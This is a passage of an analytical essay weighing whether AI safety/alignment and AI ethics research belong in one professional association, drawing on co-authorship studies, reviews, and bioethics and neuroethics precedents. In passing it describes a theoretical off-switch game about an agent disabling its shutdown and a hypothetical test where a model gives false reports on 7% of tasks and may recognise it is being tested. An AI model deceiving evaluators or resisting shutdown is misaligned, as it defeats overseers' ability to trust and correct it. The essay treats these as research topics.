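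Most of these arguments do little to settle the question. Tegmark is right that extinction would make humanity's other problems irrelevant, but how much to spend on preventing it depends on how likely it is and how much the spending would help. The eugenics argument is about where ideas came from, but a method for supervising AI systems could work regardless of what the people who influenced its inventors believed.

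The distraction argument is easier to check, at least for research papers. Safety papers multiplied at the ten conferences Silva counted, but ethics papers also rose, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of the total stayed fairly steady. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, their share fell to 4.2%. So researchers have not abandoned ethics, though grants and politicians' attention may still have shifted away from it.

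### How wide the gap is

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and each author by the same calculation across all of that person's papers. Their co-authorship network covered the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

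The study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. If researchers had picked co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50%, judging by the study's separate rates for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%).

However, part of this result comes from the method. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint papers, which makes their scores more similar. Someone whose papers contain only safety keywords therefore cannot have written with someone whose papers contain only ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but that does not remove the problem. They also found that 51% of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. One stray keyword is enough to put someone in this group, so the figure exaggerates how many people work in both fields, but it is still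 hard to reconcile with two closed camps.

Roytburg and Miller describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this fragility is to be expected wherever a few people write many papers. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of pairs within safety and 15.0% within ethics. Ethics researchers are apparently about as far from one another as they are from safety researchers.

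The study leaves out journals, preprints and the Alignment Forum, and researchers can learn from each other's work without coauthoring papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how papers in each field discuss the other. They collected 1,775 ethics papers, all from AIES and FAccT, and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints. They then used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field's positions and combined ideas from both fields.

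It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 tried to bridge the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field's outlook. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other's outlook (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to try to bridge the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%).

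Most papers that don't mention the dispute between safety and ethics probably leave it out because it isn't relevant to their topic. An author writing about unusual inputs to an image classifier has no more reason to discuss it than a kidney specialist has to discuss the funding of cancer research. Papers on one part of AI safety might also rarely engage with other parts, and it would help to know how often they do.

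In an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh questioned whether safety research is mainly about extinction. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023, added papers they found through influential ones, and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They concluded that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering and should welcome people who doubt that AI could kill everyone.

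The review's search terms and choice of sources partly explain this result. One search term was "robust", which brings in papers by engineers who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers, and the review left out the Alignment Forum. But Silva used a much narrower definition of safety and still put only 28 of 2,182 papers under control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva assigned each paper one main topic, so an interpretability paper would not be among the 28 even if fear of an AI takeover motivated it.

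Much of this evidence comes from people who would like the fields to work together. Kasirzadeh helped organise IASEAI's 2026 conference, Roytburg and Miller published in its proceedings, and Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through it. These ties are no reason to distrust their numbers, but a researcher who preferred separation might have asked different questions.

### The argument for joint scope

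The argument for putting both fields in one association has three premises:

1. Safety and ethics researchers study the same AI systems and often the same harms.
2. Their methods overlap, so each group could learn from the other.
3. Governments pay less attention to researchers who speak with a divided voice.

The premise that safety and ethics deal with the same systems and harms is well supported. Silva lists papers that found toxicity filters and alignment training harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. A safety team that measured only how much abuse a filter removed would miss these harms.

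In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that "AI safety" should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Work on bias and privacy would then be safety work, and anyone who wanted to give it a lower priority would have to show that it prevented less harm. They think that how researchers define a field affects whom they read and work with, and which experts governments consult.

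But their definition leaves out some of AI ethics, as they acknowledge. Some ethicists ask who has the right to use AI to govern other people, or whether a bank owes a rejected borrower an explanation even if the explanation would prevent no harm. Their work would fit poorly in an association devoted to preventing harm.

Safety and ethics researchers use overlapping methods. Both study how to learn people's preferences, try to explain what models are doing, and complain that benchmarks often don't measure what they are meant to. In Silva's sample, 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers use automated metrics. However, 38% of safety papers and 2% of ethics papers examine the inside of a model, while 10.5% of ethics papers and 1.1% of safety papers include studies of people. The two groups could learn from each other because of these differences, but they could do so through joint papers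 and workshops without sharing an association.

#### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on theory

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, made the best-developed case for a common voice. They borrowed a term from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", for an arrangement in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unresolved. Such an agreement suits urgent decisions where the dispute is unlikely to end soon. For example, someone worried about surveillance today might support limits on AI systems that manipulate opinion. So might someone who fears that a future government could use such systems to make its values permanent.

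Stix and Maas give three historical examples. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and arguably missed a chance to guide policy on the field. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and set common standards for recombinant DNA research. Earlier, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals, won over officials and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

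Three selected examples can't show that unity usually works. The two successes did not require a merger, since the biologists needed a conference and the missile experts needed a shared policy. Stix and Maas themselves say that the AI communities need not fully merge and that diversity is generally good for a field.

They also warn that such an agreement may break down when circumstances change, cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy, or be too vague to matter. A rule that companies must test new models for both dangerous capabilities and discrimination would avoid the vagueness of a joint statement that AI should be safe and fair. It would also fill a gap, because according to Silva most leading developers' safety frameworks set no level of discrimination at which the developer must act. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

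The three premises therefore support cooperation, and an association is one way to organise it. With an association already in place, researchers don't have to build a new coalition for each new question.

### The argument against joint scope

The argument for keeping alignment separate also has three premises:

1. A discipline needs shared standards of good work.
2. Safety and ethics researchers judge work differently.
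3. A broad label hides what alignment is about.

An association can survive without common standards, as the risk analysts' society has, but its survival doesn't show that risk analysis is a discipline. The first premise therefore matters mainly to alignment researchers who want to build a discipline, and less to those who want meetings or a voice in policy.

Bo and colleagues, who surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, provide the best evidence on how the groups judge work. Technical, governance and sociotechnical researchers (who study AI together with the people and institutions around it) rated the severity of four risks similarly, including biased decisions and human extinction. They differed more over evidence. Technical researchers saw less advantage in studying people directly, and one worried that qualitative findings might be "easier to manipulate than quantitative ones". A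 sociotechnical researcher defended small studies, saying "you can still learn a lot from 10 people" if the questions are good.

The difference was modest. For serious risks that already exist, the survey's estimates imply that even technical researchers rated studies of people as more useful than the alternatives. But most respondents had attended a conference on both safety and ethics, so they were probably more open to other methods than colleagues who had not.

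The premise about the label is the strongest of the three. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, only 37 were mainly about the theory of agents and 113 about supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. IASEAI's 2026 proceedings also seem to contain few alignment papers. A student would get a poor idea of what alignment is from a joint association's programme.

Ethics researchers also have reasons to be wary of a merged association. Silva warns against absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". One of Bo's interviewees felt that IASEAI still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". IASEAI's largest known funder is an institute that Tegmark co-founded. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour work on shared problems but accept that separate communities may think more independently. If one side of a merged association had most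 of the money, the other might lose its independence as well as its name.

### Three papers and one review pool

Suppose that one group of reviewers had to judge a theorem about AI agents, a test for deception and an audit of hiring software.

The theorem is about whether an agent would let its user switch it off. The agent is considering an action whose value to the user, *u*, could be positive or negative. Acting without permission has an expected value of E[*u*], and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the agent proposes the action and waits, the user allows it only when *u* is positive, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(*u*, 0)], which is at least as high as either alternative. If *u* is 10 with a probability of 60% and −20 with a probability of 40%, for example, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 6. An agent that cares only about the user's interests therefore never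 gains by disabling its off switch.

This is a simple version of the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Alignment Journal has studied. A reviewer can check the proof in minutes but needs longer to decide whether the result matters, because it depends on the assumptions that users always know what is good for them and that asking them has no downside.

In the deception test, researchers give a model 200 tasks on which a false report would earn a higher score, and it makes a false report on 14 of them (7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 11%). Reviewers would want to know whether the model was deceiving or making mistakes, and whether it had recognised the test.

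For the hiring audit, researchers send 1,000 pairs of CVs through screening software. The CVs in each pair are identical except that one has a name more common among white Americans and the other has a name more common among Black Americans. The software passes 300 of the first group and 210 of the second. The ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Reviewers would ask whether the names also suggest social class, and whether employers use the software the way the researchers did.

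| Paper | Hardest question for reviewers | Most useful reviewer | Would the Alignment Journal consider it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch theorem | Do the assumptions fit any system that people might build? | Mathematician or decision theorist | Yes, if the result is new |
| Deception test | Is a false report a lie or a mistake? | Experimental machine learning researcher | Only with a theoretical or conceptual advance |
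| Hiring audit | Do the names measure race or class? | Social scientist or employment lawyer | Unlikely for now |

The two experiments have more in common with each other than with the theorem. In both, researchers vary a system's inputs, count its outputs, and then have to show that the count measures the right thing. An experienced auditor of hiring software might well find faults in the deception test that an agent theorist would miss. The differences in standards therefore don't follow the boundary between safety and ethics, and a society for alignment alone would still need different reviewers for proofs and experiments.

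An editor could handle all three papers by sending each to suitable reviewers, as large conferences do. Choosing between them would be harder if the programme had room for only one. A correct theorem with doubtful assumptions and a careful audit of one product are good in different ways, and the decision would probably depend on which field had more reviewers. AAAI reduces this problem by giving its alignment track separate criteria, and a joint association could do the same.

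### Two existing choices of scope

IASEAI chose to cover both safety and ethics, and its Council includes several people who work on AI's effects on society. This should help it when it speaks to governments about the people AI affects. A Council like this would be less useful for deciding which of two alignment proofs was more important, though it has not been asked to do that.

Bo and colleagues interviewed some of the people who attended the association's 2026 conference. They report that interviewees liked having a venue for several disciplines but found the opportunities for bridging them superficial, and one said that it "didn't quite work this year". This was only the association's second conference, and the organisers may get better at connecting the disciplines.

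The Alignment Journal's editors chose a narrow scope that excludes most work on ethics and governance for now, but they welcome social choice theory and moral philosophy, including metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true). The journal could therefore publish a philosopher's argument about what it would mean for an AI system to have correct values, but probably not a hiring audit.

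The editors are also unlikely to accept papers on security engineering, which many people would call safety work. A journal this narrow can develop consistent standards, but it has little useful material for a government official who wants advice on next year's rules.

### Bioethics merged, and neuroethics stayed separate

American bioethicists chose a broad association in 1998, when the Society for Health and Human Values, the Society for Bioethics Consultation and the American Association of Bioethics merged to form the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities. Its members, who include philosophers, doctors, nurses, lawyers, chaplains, and scholars of history and literature, have no common method.

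The merged society's clearest achievements are in setting standards for people who advise hospitals on ethical problems. It issued core competencies, then a code of ethics in 2014 and a certification programme in 2018. It did much less public advocacy, because its early bylaws kept it from taking positions on substantive moral and policy questions. After a long argument, it made an exception for matters such as academic freedom and professional standards. Its members disagree about abortion and assisted dying, so staying silent on such questions probably helped keep the society together.

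Neuroscience has a separate society for ethics. The Society for Neuroscience dates from 1969 and has tens of thousands of members. In 2006 a much smaller group founded what is now the International Neuroethics Society to study questions such as the privacy of brain data. The neuroethics society holds its own meetings and has an affiliated journal, *AJOB Neuroscience*. The larger society still gives the subject some attention, including a neuroethics lecture at its annual meeting.

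Having a separate society does not seem to have kept neuroethicists from advising on policy. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who helped found the neuroethics society, co-chaired the group that advised the US National Institutes of Health on the ethics of its large brain research programme, the BRAIN Initiative. In 2018 the group published its guiding principles in *The Journal of Neuroscience*, which belongs to the Society for Neuroscience. Officials choose such advisers as individuals, so the neuroethics society may deserve only a little of the credit.

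Neither example matches AI closely. The bioethics merger combined people who studied the human side of medicine but did not bring in medical researchers as a group. Neuroethicists mostly comment on science that other people do, whereas AI ethics researchers do a good deal of technical work themselves. In Silva's count, about two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at machine learning and language conferences. Safety and ethics researchers both worry about a much larger field that neither group controls, which makes them a little more like the bioethicists who merged. If that comparison holds, a single association such as IASEAI can set professional standards for a varied membership but may find it hard to speak for its members on contested questions.

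### Influence and identity as separate aims

An arrangement that helps researchers influence policy may do little to make alignment a discipline, and the reverse is also true. The main options have different strengths:

| Arrangement | Influence on policy | Identity as a discipline |
|---|---|---|
| One association with common standards | Many members and a wide range of expertise, but a risk of vague statements | Weak, because alignment is a small part of the whole |
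| Separate societies | Good when they agree on a particular measure, but they have to negotiate each time | Strong, if alignment researchers can agree among themselves |
| One association with separate sections | Nearly as good as a single association, if the rules for statements are clear | Fairly strong, if each section controls its own reviewing |

Separate sections, like the specialty groups in the Society for Risk Analysis, seem to be the best way to pursue both safety and ethics within one association. In IASEAI, an alignment section and an ethics section could each elect officers, choose reviewers and decide what counts as good work. They could share a conference, where someone who designs toxicity filters might meet someone who has studied the people whose speech those filters remove.

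Issuing statements would be the hard part. Suppose IASEAI had 2,000 members, 150 of whom did alignment research. In an ordinary vote, the alignment researchers would have 7.5% of the votes and could almost never change the result. If every statement needed a majority in each section, 76 of them could block a statement that all the other members supported. Separate vote counts, like those for company staff, would avoid this, and a section could speak in its own name when it disagreed. Joint statements could then follow Stix and Maas's advice by naming a specific measure and letting each section explain its own reasons.

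Alignment researchers could also get most of these benefits without waiting for IASEAI to reorganise. If they formed a section of AAAI, and AAAI agreed, the section could join IASEAI as an affiliate. Its members would judge alignment research by their own standards and work with ethics researchers on particular policies, and IASEAI could consult the section about alignment researchers' views. If the partnership failed, the section could leave without breaking up either association.
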